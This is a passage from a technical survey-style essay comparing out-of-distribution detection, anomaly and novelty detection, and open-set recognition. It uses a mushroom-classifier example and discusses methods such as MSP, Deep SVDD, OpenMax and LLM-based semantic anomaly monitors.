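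| Hound dogs | 12 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

Both methods beat chance in every case, but only slightly for snakes and spiders. The results for fungi look encouraging for the mushroom classifier, but its task is harder because the death cap and the fly agaric belong to the same genus, whereas the six fungi classes include stinkhorns, earthstars and coral fungi, which differ greatly in shape. Even among these six, the MSP result ranged from 52.4% for stinkhorns to 25.4% for coral fungi.

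Ahmed and Courville improved some of the results by also training the network to predict how far a picture had been rotated. The average for MSP on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.9% to 40.2%. The gain on the fungi was smaller, from 42.6% to 44.2%. They had expected the task to help because it encourages a network to learn the shape of whole objects rather than just colour and texture.

Withholding a class doesn't remove every shortcut, because a detector can still flag the class by its background. Ahmed and Courville point out that people tend to photograph ringneck snakes in their hands and race cars on race tracks. To reduce this effect, they suggest running several rounds of the test, each with different classes withheld. Their experiments are strong evidence against the old benchmarks, but the claim that a detector should ignore snow depends instead on the argument about what users want.

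### When the model cannot or should not generalize

Yang and colleagues also say that the relevant distribution depends on the application, but that for most machine-learning tasks it is the distribution of labels. By that default, the death cap is out-of-distribution and a chanterelle in snow is not.

They then offer another definition, under which OOD detection looks for samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Here, "does not want to" must refer to a decision by the model's developers. The definition covers cases in which they would rather the model gave no answer under unfamiliar conditions, even if all the classes are known.

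Game-playing systems are one exception. Many learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and by design do not transfer to other environments, so they should refuse to act when the environment differs from the one in training. Medical image classification is another exception, because errors are high-risk. Yang and colleagues say that the model should predict only for samples exactly from the training distribution, and they treat privacy-sensitive applications the same way. For these systems, a change in P(X) is enough to justify refusal. For instance, a hospital might not use a classifier on scans from a new type of machine until someone has tested it on them.

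We can't take the word "exactly" literally, because every new patient's scan differs from the scans in training. Someone still has to decide how much difference is too much. A system that makes these exceptions also withholds many answers that would have been correct. Because one wrong answer can kill, the developer of the mushroom classifier might accept this and refuse all pictures taken in snow.

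For ordinary image classifiers, the two definitions agree only if "cannot" refers to what a model is expected to do. Yang and colleagues write that such models are expected to generalize to covariate shift and are unable to generalize only when semantic shift occurs. This is wrong as a description of actual networks, many of which do very badly on known classes that look different from the training images. If "cannot" instead refers to what a given network can do, the misclassified snowy chanterelle is out-of-distribution even though it belongs to a known class.

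### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, take that reading as their starting point. A detector should accept a picture if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, whatever the cause of the error. With f(x) for the classifier's label and y for the true one, the target is

z = +1 if f(x) = y, and z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y.

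New-class pictures always get −1. Pictures of known classes can get either value, even ordinary ones that look just like the training data. The target can also change if the developer changes the classifier.

Earlier researchers disagreed about pictures that show a known class but look different from the training pictures. Some wanted to reject them all, and others wanted to accept them all. Averly and Chao show that rejecting them all suits an imaginary classifier that always gets such pictures wrong, while accepting them all suits one that always gets them right.

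They tested both policies on classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled only 24.1% of sketches of those classes correctly, so a detector that accepted every sketch would let through about three wrong answers for each right one. On ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, ResNet-50 got 36.2% right and a version of CLIP got 60.6%. A detector that rejected all of ImageNet-R would therefore reject many pictures that CLIP labels correctly. Such a detector would also be hard to build from MSP, because the better a classifier handles a change of style, the less the change shows in its scores. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, MSP accepted 71.6% of the ImageNet-R pictures for ResNet-50 and 92.3% for CLIP.

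The main study tested five detection methods on several networks. All five work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The test data included eight datasets of new classes and four of known classes whose images looked different from the training images. MSP was best at finding misclassified images of known classes, and generally also at separating correct from incorrect predictions on the four datasets of different-looking images. On new classes, the best method depended on the network.

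More accurate classifiers generally made new classes easier to detect, but with GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, detection got worse as accuracy rose. Ahmed and Courville had earlier warned against relying on accuracy. When they hid a random patch near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training picture, accuracy rose from 96.03% to 96.27% while average precision fell from 34.92% to 34.41%. That fall is no larger than the variation between their runs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

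Averly and Chao also suggest a change that is useful whichever target one prefers. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of known-class pictures pass, including some that the classifier gets wrong. Requiring only that 95% of the *correctly classified* pictures pass allows a stricter threshold, because misclassified pictures tend to have low scores. With ResNet-50, all five methods then accepted fewer new-class pictures.

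The best objection to their proposal is that it groups together faults that need different remedies. If the classifier fails on snowy pictures, the developer can add some to the training set. If death caps turn up, the developer needs a new label, or at least a permanent warning. A biologist searching for undescribed species has even less use for a detector that mostly flags blurred photographs of common ones. Their own results fit this objection, since the method that was best at catching misclassified images of known classes had no such lead on new classes, so setting a single target doesn't guarantee that one detector will handle both well.

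### Out-of-model-scope detection

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, arrived at much the same target from safety engineering. They study runtime monitors, components that reject unsafe predictions while a system is in use. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and call detecting all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. They see OOD detection as only a proxy for this task, based on the assumption that a network performs well on data like its training data and poorly on the rest.

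They give two reasons to distrust the proxy. First, the boundary of "in-distribution" is vague. When they brighten CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step is the obvious place where the pictures stop being in-distribution. Second, even with a clear boundary, a network would classify some pictures outside it correctly and some inside it incorrectly, so a perfect OOD detector would withhold those correct answers and let those errors through.

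Guérin and colleagues concede that new classes are a partial exception. The boundary is clearer, because a picture of a dinosaur plainly belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Rejecting the picture also can't discard a correct answer, because every class the classifier can choose is wrong. But a detector of new classes isn't meant to catch errors on familiar-looking pictures. If the classifier was trained on penny buns and calls one a chanterelle, the detector is still supposed to accept the picture.

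Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 OOD datasets with two network designs. The datasets covered new classes, changes such as blur and brightness, and adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to fool the network. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the best one for catching errors. They also got better monitors by fitting them only on training images that the classifier had classified correctly.

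The most practical argument against the narrow definition is that researchers don't need a proxy for wrong predictions. Test images come with true labels, so researchers can easily check which predictions are wrong. Defenders of the definition can answer that the results of this check apply only to the network being tested. A set of new-class images stays valid for every classifier with the same label list, so different teams can use it to compare detectors. This matters less to an engineer who has to certify a single system.

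Safety research has taken up the idea. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same target to study how to choose thresholds, partly because this avoids arguments about what counts as OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. It also loosens the definition of scope from inputs the model predicts correctly to inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This tolerance suits a task in which a small measurement error does no harm.

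### Three mushroom pictures

Suppose none of the training pictures contained snow. Users submit a snow-covered chanterelle that the classifier labels correctly, another that it labels "penny bun", and a death cap that it labels "fly agaric". The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each definition.

| What the detector should flag | Snowy chanterelle, right label | Snowy chanterelle, wrong label | Death cap |
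|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the training distribution | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| New classes only | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Any wrong prediction | Accept | Flag | Flag |

The first row follows from the broad question that Hendrycks and Gimpel asked and from the exception that Yang and colleagues make for cautious systems. The second follows from Yang and colleagues' default definition and from Ahmed and Courville's argument. Averly and Chao support the third, as do Guérin and colleagues.

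Under all of these definitions, a detector would flag the death cap. They differ on the misread chanterelle, where the narrow definition has a serious drawback. Confusing two edible species does little harm, but snow could also make the classifier mistake a fly agaric for a chanterelle. A perfect detector of new classes would accept that picture too. Ahmed and Courville could rightly reply that the developer should fix the classifier, but that does not protect the picker in the meantime.

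Suppose users submit 1,000 pictures: 700 ordinary pictures of the listed species, 200 snowy pictures of the same species and 100 pictures of death caps, which aren't listed. If the classifier mislabels 5% of the ordinary pictures, 40% of the snowy ones and all the death caps, it makes 35 + 80 + 100 = 215 errors.

| Perfect detector of | Pictures flagged | Errors missed | Correct labels withheld |
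|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference from training | 300 | 35 | 120 |
| New classes | 100 | 115 | 0 |
| Wrong predictions | 215 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer switches to a more robust network that mislabels only 5% of the snowy pictures too, the new-class detector misses 45 errors instead of 115. The detector that flags any difference still misses 35, but it withholds 190 correct labels instead of 120. So the narrow definition works best with a classifier that handles changes in appearance well, and flagging every difference makes more sense with one that doesn't. The detector in the last row would always be preferable if it existed, but it would have to recognize every mistake the classifier makes.

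A developer can also run two detectors, one for new species and one for doubtful labels, each with its own warning, such as "This may be a species I don't know" for the first and "Please take a clearer picture" for the second. Separate warnings are useful because the user needs to act differently in each case.

### Objections to the term itself

In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. They criticize the standard definition, a difference in distribution, and instead propose four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Death caps, which lie outside the listed classes, would most naturally be complement data. Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for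 stating the scope of the shift studied.

A difference in distribution is a poor way to judge whether a single picture is OOD, as the example of a good season for penny buns showed. Guérin and colleagues discuss a more precise alternative, which counts a *set* of pictures as OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous once someone has chosen the level, but it can't be used to decide whether the one picture a mushroom picker has just taken is OOD.

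Defenders of the usual vocabulary can fairly say that context makes the term clear within OOD detection, because readers know what a paper measured once it lists the known classes and defines OOD as everything else. The term is less clear outside that field, because researchers who study OOD *generalization* use it for images of known classes that look different from the training images, which they want the classifier to label correctly. "Better performance on OOD data" can therefore mean that a classifier names more sketches correctly or that a detector rejects more new species, and a reader who sees only that phrase cannot tell which.

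## How do anomaly detection and novelty detection relate to semantic shift?

Anomaly detection and novelty detection can both flag a death cap without a list of species. Anomaly detection flags anything that departs from a description of what is normal, whether a new kind of object or a scratch on a familiar one. Novelty detection is closer to semantic shift because it flags things that were missing from the training data, though it is often defined more loosely.

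### Normality comes first

Statisticians were formally defining "discordant observations" as early as the 19th century, according to Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. Their own definition of an anomaly is an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To make this exact, they write p⁺(x) for the probability density of normal data and call x an anomaly if

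p⁺(x) ≤ τ

where the threshold τ is low enough that few normal items fall below it. Methods differ in what they assume about normal data, and Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, in *Anomaly Detection* (2009), organize their survey of the field around those assumptions.

The formula contains no labels. If a developer applied it to the mushroom pictures, the three species would merge into one normal distribution, and the detector would classify each picture only as "normal" or "anomalous", without identifying a species such as penny bun. Semantic shift does depend on the label, so a picture can meet either definition without meeting the other.

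Suppose the detector measures only cap width, which in the training pictures follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. About 95% of the training mushrooms are then between 6.1 and 13.9 cm wide. A detector set to a 5% false alarm rate flags everything outside that range, including a 15 cm penny bun, but it accepts a 9 cm death cap. Better features would make the two definitions agree more often, though they would still differ on a very odd penny bun.

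Merging the species can also make the detector less accurate on a rare one. If chanterelles make up only 2% of the training pictures, the detector could flag every chanterelle and still stay within its 5% allowance. A developer who has the labels can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each species.

### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level sensory anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from high-level semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. On an assembly line that makes bolts, a scratched bolt is a sensory anomaly because it is still a bolt and only its surface is wrong. A screw among the bolts is a semantic anomaly, however well made it is. In the mushroom case, a slug-eaten penny bun would be a sensory anomaly and a death cap a semantic one.

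A sensory anomaly resembles covariate shift, since the class stays the same and the appearance changes, but it calls for a different response. The factory should remove the scratched bolt, while the mushroom app should still recognize the half-eaten penny bun. A detector that works for the factory would therefore raise false alarms in the app.

Detecting the two kinds of anomaly also requires different features. A scratch shows up in a small patch of pixels, but a dog with fur like a particular cat's can be closer to that cat in raw pixels than some cat breeds are to one another. To flag the dog, a detector needs features such as whiskers and slit pupils, which Ruff and colleagues consider inherently difficult to learn without labels. They also report that normalizing flows, models that compute the density of an image exactly, often assign high density to anomalous images. Low-level features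 seem to dominate the calculation.

### Novelty detection

*A review of novelty detection*, by Pimentel and colleagues (2014), defines the task as recognizing test data that "differ in some respect" from the training data. Taken literally, this includes a chanterelle in snow, even if chanterelles are one of the training classes. The review adds that people typically use novelty detection when they have too few abnormal examples to model the non-normal classes explicitly. This is common in safety-critical systems, which produce plenty of normal data but few abnormal examples.

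Researchers often look for novelties and anomalies for different reasons. According to Ruff and colleagues, a novelty is a reason to update the model to a "new normal", while an anomaly is often interesting in itself, like a patient who survives a disease for an unusually long time. A biologist doing novelty detection would collect pictures of the unfamiliar mushroom until there were enough to add a species to the classifier. A bank doing fraud detection would not add a suspicious payment to its examples of normal ones. This distinction doesn't always hold, since some anomalies are just measurement errors.

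Anomaly detection also allows abnormal examples in training. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff et al., 2019) reports that training on even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection considerably, but cautions that anomalies need not resemble one another. A detector trained to flag death caps and shoes may therefore miss some other mushroom. In novelty detection, training on death caps would defeat the purpose because they would no longer be new, although the detector could still give a useful warning about them.

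Novelty detection is also more closely tied to new categories, though not strictly. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the usual distinctions with cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. How this scheme classifies a death cap depends on what the developer calls normal. If normal means the three listed species, the death cap is an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution. If normal means whatever grows in a certain wood, and death caps have just spread there, the death cap is a novelty. It is a new class in both cases, because the classifier has the same three labels.

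Many researchers use "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues explain the distinction but then call all such cases anomalies, because the detection methods are essentially the same. Ahmed and Courville use "anomaly detection" for finding shifts that are semantic in a given context, and note that other researchers use anomaly, novelty and outlier detection as names for OOD detection. Pimentel and colleagues say that novelty detection may be seen as one-class classification, and *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) uses that name for anomaly detection too. A reader can therefore learn more about an experiment from its training data and choice of abnormal test images than from the name of the task.

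### One-class learning and Deep SVDD

In the one-class setting, all normal data form a single class, even if they include several species. For example, pictures of chanterelles, fly agarics and penny buns are one-class data if the developer pools them without labels. In the multi-class setting, the developer keeps the labels and the detector can use them.

Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), the method that the 2018 paper introduced, is a widely known one-class method. Its simpler version works as follows:

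1. A neural network φ converts each image x into a list of numbers φ(x), which we can treat as a point in space.
2. The developer runs training images through the untrained or partly trained network, takes the average of the resulting points, and fixes it as the centre c.
3. Training adjusts the network to bring the normal images close to the centre. It minimizes the average of ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² over the training images, plus a penalty on large weights.
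4. For a new image, the anomaly score is s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖², the squared distance from the centre. If the score is above a threshold, the detector flags the image.

In the experiments, the starting weights came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. This is why *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the centre as the average of the autoencoder's compressed codes.

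Suppose penny buns are the only normal class, the space has two dimensions and the centre is (0, 0). An ordinary penny bun at (0.1, 0.2) has a score of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A death cap at (1, 2) has a score of 1 + 4 = 5, so any threshold between the two scores separates them. High scores mean "anomalous" here, the reverse of the detection scores used earlier for classifiers.

The training objective has an unwanted solution in which the network sends *every* image to the centre. The average distance is then zero, but a death cap also gets a score of zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. It can happen when a layer ignores its input and outputs only its bias terms, which are constants that the layer adds to its result. To prevent this, they remove all bias terms, avoid activation functions that level off at a nonzero value (since these can act as a bias), and keep the centre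 fixed during training.

#### What the labels would add

Even without collapse, a small distance from the centre doesn't guarantee that an image is normal. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Deep SVDD pulls the training images towards the centre but doesn't make them fill the surrounding sphere evenly. Large regions of the sphere may contain no normal images.

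Suppose that after training on the three pooled mushroom species, Deep SVDD places the chanterelles around (1, 0), the fly agarics around (−0.5, 0.87) and the penny buns around (−0.5, −0.87), each at a distance of about 1 from the centre. A death cap placed at (0.1, 0), in the empty space between them, would have a score of 0.01, while a typical picture of a listed species would have a score of about 1. Deep SVDD would therefore rate the death cap as more normal than the mushrooms it was trained on.

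With labels, the developer could give each species its own centre and score a picture by its squared distance from the nearest centre. The death cap's score would be 0.9² = 0.81, while typical pictures of the listed species would score near zero.

Labels also affect which features the network learns. Deep SVDD lowers its training loss by discarding differences among normal images, including those between species. A classifier has to keep some of those differences, and they may also help it detect a new species. The 2020 review by Ruff and colleagues cites evidence that information about the classes within the normal data helps detect semantic anomalies.

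But labels don't guarantee useful features. Ahmed and Courville imagine training data with only one kind of furry animal. A classifier could recognize it from fur texture alone and do well on the usual test, then fail to detect that another furry animal is new, even though its shape is completely different.

Deep SVDD is still a sensible choice if there are no labels. A factory may have thousands of pictures of good bolts and no reason to sort them into classes, so it wouldn't matter that the detector can't classify them.

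### Two benchmarks from ten digits

Using MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, Ruff and colleagues (2018) treat one of the ten digits as normal and the other nine as anomalous. They train on about 6,000 pictures of the normal digit, test on 10,000 pictures of all ten digits, and repeat this with each digit as the normal one. A multi-class benchmark might instead train a classifier on labeled pictures of six digits and treat the other four digits as new classes.

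| | One normal digit | Six known digits |
|---|---|---|
| Labels within the normal data | None | Six |
| Abnormal or new digits | Nine | Four |
| Their approximate share of the test pictures | 90% | 40% |
| Correct response to a normal picture | Accept | Accept and name the digit |

Both designs meet the support condition for semantic shift. In the one-digit design, the list of known classes just has a single entry.

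Deep SVDD's AUROC on the digits ranged from 88.5% when 5 was the normal class to 99.7% when 1 was. With the same design on CIFAR-10, it ranged only from 50.8% for birds, close to chance, to 75.9% for ships. On deer, frogs and trucks, older methods that don't use neural networks beat all the deep methods. Ruff and colleagues suggest that these classes have strong overall patterns. Deer pictures tend to share similar colours, as do frog pictures, and most truck pictures divide into street and sky. So even when every anomaly belongs to a new class, a detector can find some of them without recognizing any object.

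Ahmed and Courville discourage the design with one normal class. It uses a dataset that someone built for telling many classes apart, then removes that task. In practice, they argue, one-class problems usually involve subtle variations of the same object, not a mixture of very different categories. They also assume that real anomalies are rare, whereas here they make up 90% of the test pictures. (This doesn't affect AUROC, but a detector that flagged everything would be right nine times out of ten.)

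The design has a practical advantage because real anomalies are hard to collect, while a classification dataset supplies plenty of labelled substitutes. It is a reasonable first test of a one-class method, but a poor guide to how well a mushroom app would work, since the app is trained on labelled images of several species.

The 2018 paper also includes a test that is closer to the practice Ahmed and Courville describe. Ruff and colleagues trained on 780 pictures of stop signs, then tested whether Deep SVDD could find 20 maliciously altered stop signs among 270 normal ones. Deep SVDD's AUROC was 80.3%, compared with 79.1% for an autoencoder and 73.8% for the best older method. But every test picture showed a stop sign, so this more realistic one-class problem contained no semantic shift.

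### Semantic anomalies without a new class

The bed in the kitchen from Ahmed and Courville's argument is a semantic anomaly for a scene classifier, although "bed" and "kitchen" are both familiar categories. The 2020 review calls such cases contextual anomalies. A day below freezing is normal in Antarctica but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest, so normality depends on the context t, and the relevant density is p⁺(x|t) instead of p⁺(x). Similarly, a fresh chanterelle in a photograph from January might be worth checking, but a detector of new classes should accept it because the app knows the species.

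#### Traffic lights on a truck

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses "semantic anomaly" only for misleading combinations of individually familiar things. This is narrower than Ruff and colleagues' meaning, which includes objects from new classes. The paper's motivating cases come from Tesla cars, which reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. In these cases, the car's vision system had arguably recognized the objects correctly.

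Elhafsi and colleagues recreated such scenes in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector converted the camera picture into a written list of objects and their surroundings. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then reasoned step by step about whether anything on the list could cause the car to make a mistake. The test contained 50 anomalies, including strange objects on the road such as an elephant and a boat. For comparison, they also tested SCOD, which estimates the vision system's uncertainty, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a picture's features are.

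| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms when no anomaly was in view |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

The language model found far more of the anomalies, but its 92% detection rate overstates how well it did. An anomaly counted as detected if the model raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, whereas the false-alarm rate counted each observation without an anomaly separately. In the drives that contained anomalies, the language model's false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, of the anomalies that stayed in view for ten observations.

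Most of the mistakes came from the object detector, which sometimes described real stop signs as pictures on billboards. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model found all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. This is better evidence that the model could judge the combinations, although a real car would not have perfect descriptions.

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested how well each monitor detected errors by the vision system itself, such as a misclassified object. SCOD detected 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 46%, while the language model detected only 9% with a similar false-alarm rate of 42%. A car would therefore need one monitor for misclassified objects and another for correctly classified objects in misleading places.

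They found a similar pattern with a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. Some scenes contained an extra object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these scenes and 16% of those with an unrelated extra object. An autoencoder, which flags scenes it reconstructs badly, flagged 51% and 24%, respectively. However, the flags did not reliably predict failure, because the robot failed about 30% of the time even without an extra object.

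#### The CAAD benchmark

Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, built CAAD, a benchmark for detecting familiar subjects in the wrong setting. For example, a runner is normal on a track but anomalous on a highway. The training set contains 23,000 synthetic images in 15 categories, half of them normal and half anomalous. People inspected every generated image and discarded about 20%. The test set contains 1,026 real photographs, 479 of them anomalous.

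On CAAD, which tests for objects in the wrong place, CLIP without adaptation reached an AUROC of 41.2%, which is worse than chance. It reached 86.1% on MVTec-AD, a benchmark of damaged products and surfaces, so success at detecting damage doesn't carry over to detecting misplaced objects. The best of six earlier CLIP-based anomaly detectors reached 61.5% on CAAD, and Mishra and colleagues' method reached 80.2%.

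The method derives separate representations of the subject, the setting and the whole scene, then combines them. The justification is a short proof that if a model gives the same representation to a runner on a track and a runner on a highway, no later step can label both correctly. The proof is sound, but it applies only if the two representations are identical. The results suggest that a single representation keeps some of the necessary information, since the whole-scene part of the method reached 60.5% by itself. The combination is clearly better, but the proof doesn't show that it is necessary.

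Much of the score also depends on labelled anomalies. When Mishra and colleagues trained their method only on normal scenes, as in classic one-class learning, AUROC fell to 70.4%. Qwen2-VL-2B, a general vision-language model not trained on CAAD, reached 73.1% when they asked it to rate each scene's normality. Its score fell to 69.5% when they asked how typical the scene was instead. They tested only two such models, with one and two billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

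In one case, the method wrongly flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, a common arrangement missing from its training images. Mishra and colleagues attribute the error to treating an unfamiliar combination as an incompatible one. They also warn that what counts as a normal setting varies between cultures and places, so the same photograph may need a different label elsewhere even if everyone agrees on what it shows.

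## Is open-set recognition the same problem as out-of-distribution detection?

Open-set recognition means naming the known classes and rejecting new ones. OOD detection, in its usual narrow sense, means the same thing. Under either name, a mushroom classifier trained on chanterelles but not death caps should identify a chanterelle and reject a death cap. Researchers developed the two tasks separately, with different theories, benchmarks and rules about training data. Most of these differences are conventions, but they affect the published scores.

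### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined open-set recognition. The paper used support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary. In its example, a boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds. The classifier labels everything on the dog side "dog", no matter how far it lies from any training picture, so it labels a raccoon on that side a dog.

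Their objection is that training examples justify a label only in their own neighbourhood. Far from all of them, in what Scheirer and colleagues call open space, nobody has a good basis for choosing one label over another. They measure how much of this space a classifier claims for a class:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space that the classifier labels as the class, and S is a large region that contains both O and the class's training examples. Open-space risk is therefore the fraction of the space labeled as the class that is open.

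Suppose the only feature is cap width, the penny buns in training measure 6 to 14 cm, all other widths count as open space, and S runs from 0 to 30 cm. A classifier that labels everything wider than 6 cm a penny bun covers 24 cm, of which 16 cm is open space, so its risk is 16/24 = 0.67. One that applies the label only from 5 to 15 cm covers 10 cm, of which 2 cm is open space, so its risk is 0.2. If S runs to 100 cm instead, the first classifier's risk rises to 0.91 and the second's stays at 0.2.

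A classifier could keep this risk, R_O, low by assigning almost no inputs to a known class, so Scheirer and colleagues minimize the sum R_O + λR_E, where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane to the support vector machine and adjusts both planes to reduce the sum.

Open-space risk depends on distance from the training data, which is only loosely related to class. A 9 cm death cap lies well inside the range where the second classifier can assign the label "penny bun", so it adds nothing to the risk. A chanterelle in snow may lie far from all training pictures, although its class is known. So the founding theory of open-set recognition fits the broad sense of "out-of-distribution" at least as well as it fits semantic shift.

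### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

The target classes are those the classifier has to identify. With six training classes, the same six as targets and ten classes at test time, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 0.13. A closed problem has openness 0. The mushroom classifier with death caps added at test time has openness 1 − √(6/7), or about 0.07, and the value would be the same if users submitted shoes instead of death caps.

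The openness formula predicts difficulty badly because it only counts classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, report AUROC on several standard benchmarks for a simple detector that uses the largest logit as its score. The openness values below come from the formula.

| Known classes | New classes | Openness | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 93.6 |
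| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.33 | 97.9 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.63 | 96.5 |
| 20 from TinyImageNet | 180 from TinyImageNet | 0.57 | 83.0 |

The problem with the lowest openness in the table is harder than two of the others. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen new classes on ImageNet from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from 0.18 to 0.59, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Choosing new classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points.

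### OpenMax

OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult, was the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition. It replaces softmax in a trained network and adds an "unknown" option:

1. For each class, take the training pictures that the network classified correctly and average their logits. The result is the class mean, a list with one number per class.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
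3. For a new picture, measure the distance to the means of its highest-scoring classes. The fitted curve turns each distance into a probability that the picture is an outlier for that class.
4. Lower the logits of those classes in proportion to the outlier probabilities, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes, and give the total reduction to "unknown" as its logit.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the picture if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

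The death cap's logits were 1.0 for chanterelle, 4.0 for fly agaric and 0.5 for penny bun. If OpenMax revises the top three classes, the first can lose up to two-thirds of its logit, the second up to one-third and the third nothing. Suppose the outlier probability is 0.9 for both fly agaric and chanterelle. Fly agaric then drops by 2.4 to 1.6, chanterelle drops by 0.3 to 0.7, and "unknown" receives 2.7. Softmax gives "unknown" 63% and fly agaric 21%, so the app rejects the picture. (The published formula for the reduction has the probability backwards and, taken literally, would penalize the classes that the picture fits best. This calculation follows the explanation in the text.)

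If the death cap's logits lie close to the fly agaric mean, with an outlier probability of only 0.1, "unknown" gets 4% and fly agaric 89%. Bendale and Boult concede that a shark of an unlisted species may resemble a listed one too closely for the distance to reveal it, which is why they keep the threshold in the last step. They also prove that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but they measure that risk in the space of logits, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a new species will land far from the known ones.

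"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early deep network, on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that networks confidently mislabel. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the total) than softmax with its best threshold. The gain on real new classes may be smaller, because OpenMax was especially good at rejecting fooling images.

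*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports less favourable results on African and Swedish wildlife pictures. OpenMax has AUROCs of 92.5% and 91.6% respectively, compared with 93.1% and 91.2% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline. PostMax leads on the African pictures and NNGuide on the Swedish ones, but each does worse than MSP on the other set.

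### The three differences

Yang and colleagues argue that open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection address the same problem but differ in three ways. Researchers in the two fields build benchmarks differently, open-set researchers discourage using extra training data, and OOD detection covers more kinds of task.

The two fields usually build their benchmarks differently. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset by class, as in the benchmark with six known digits. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still describes the usual OOD design as one dataset for the known classes and others for the new ones. Both fields make exceptions. Two of the open-set benchmarks in the table above take their new classes from a second dataset, and *OpenOOD* (2022), a software library for comparing OOD detectors, includes four benchmarks that split a single dataset. The choice of design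 affects results, as Ahmed and Courville's pixel detector showed.

The rule against extra data is also a custom. Yang and colleagues trace it to the theoretical guarantee that open-set researchers want on open-space risk. However, the definition by Scheirer and colleagues allows training on known negative classes and excludes from training only the classes meant to be unknown at test time. Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax with a sample of open-set images. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), which introduced a widely used measure for open-set recognition, is on Yang and colleagues' list of methods that train on outliers. Banning extra data can make comparisons between methods fairer. It restricts how developers may solve the problem, but it doesn't change the correct answer for a death cap.

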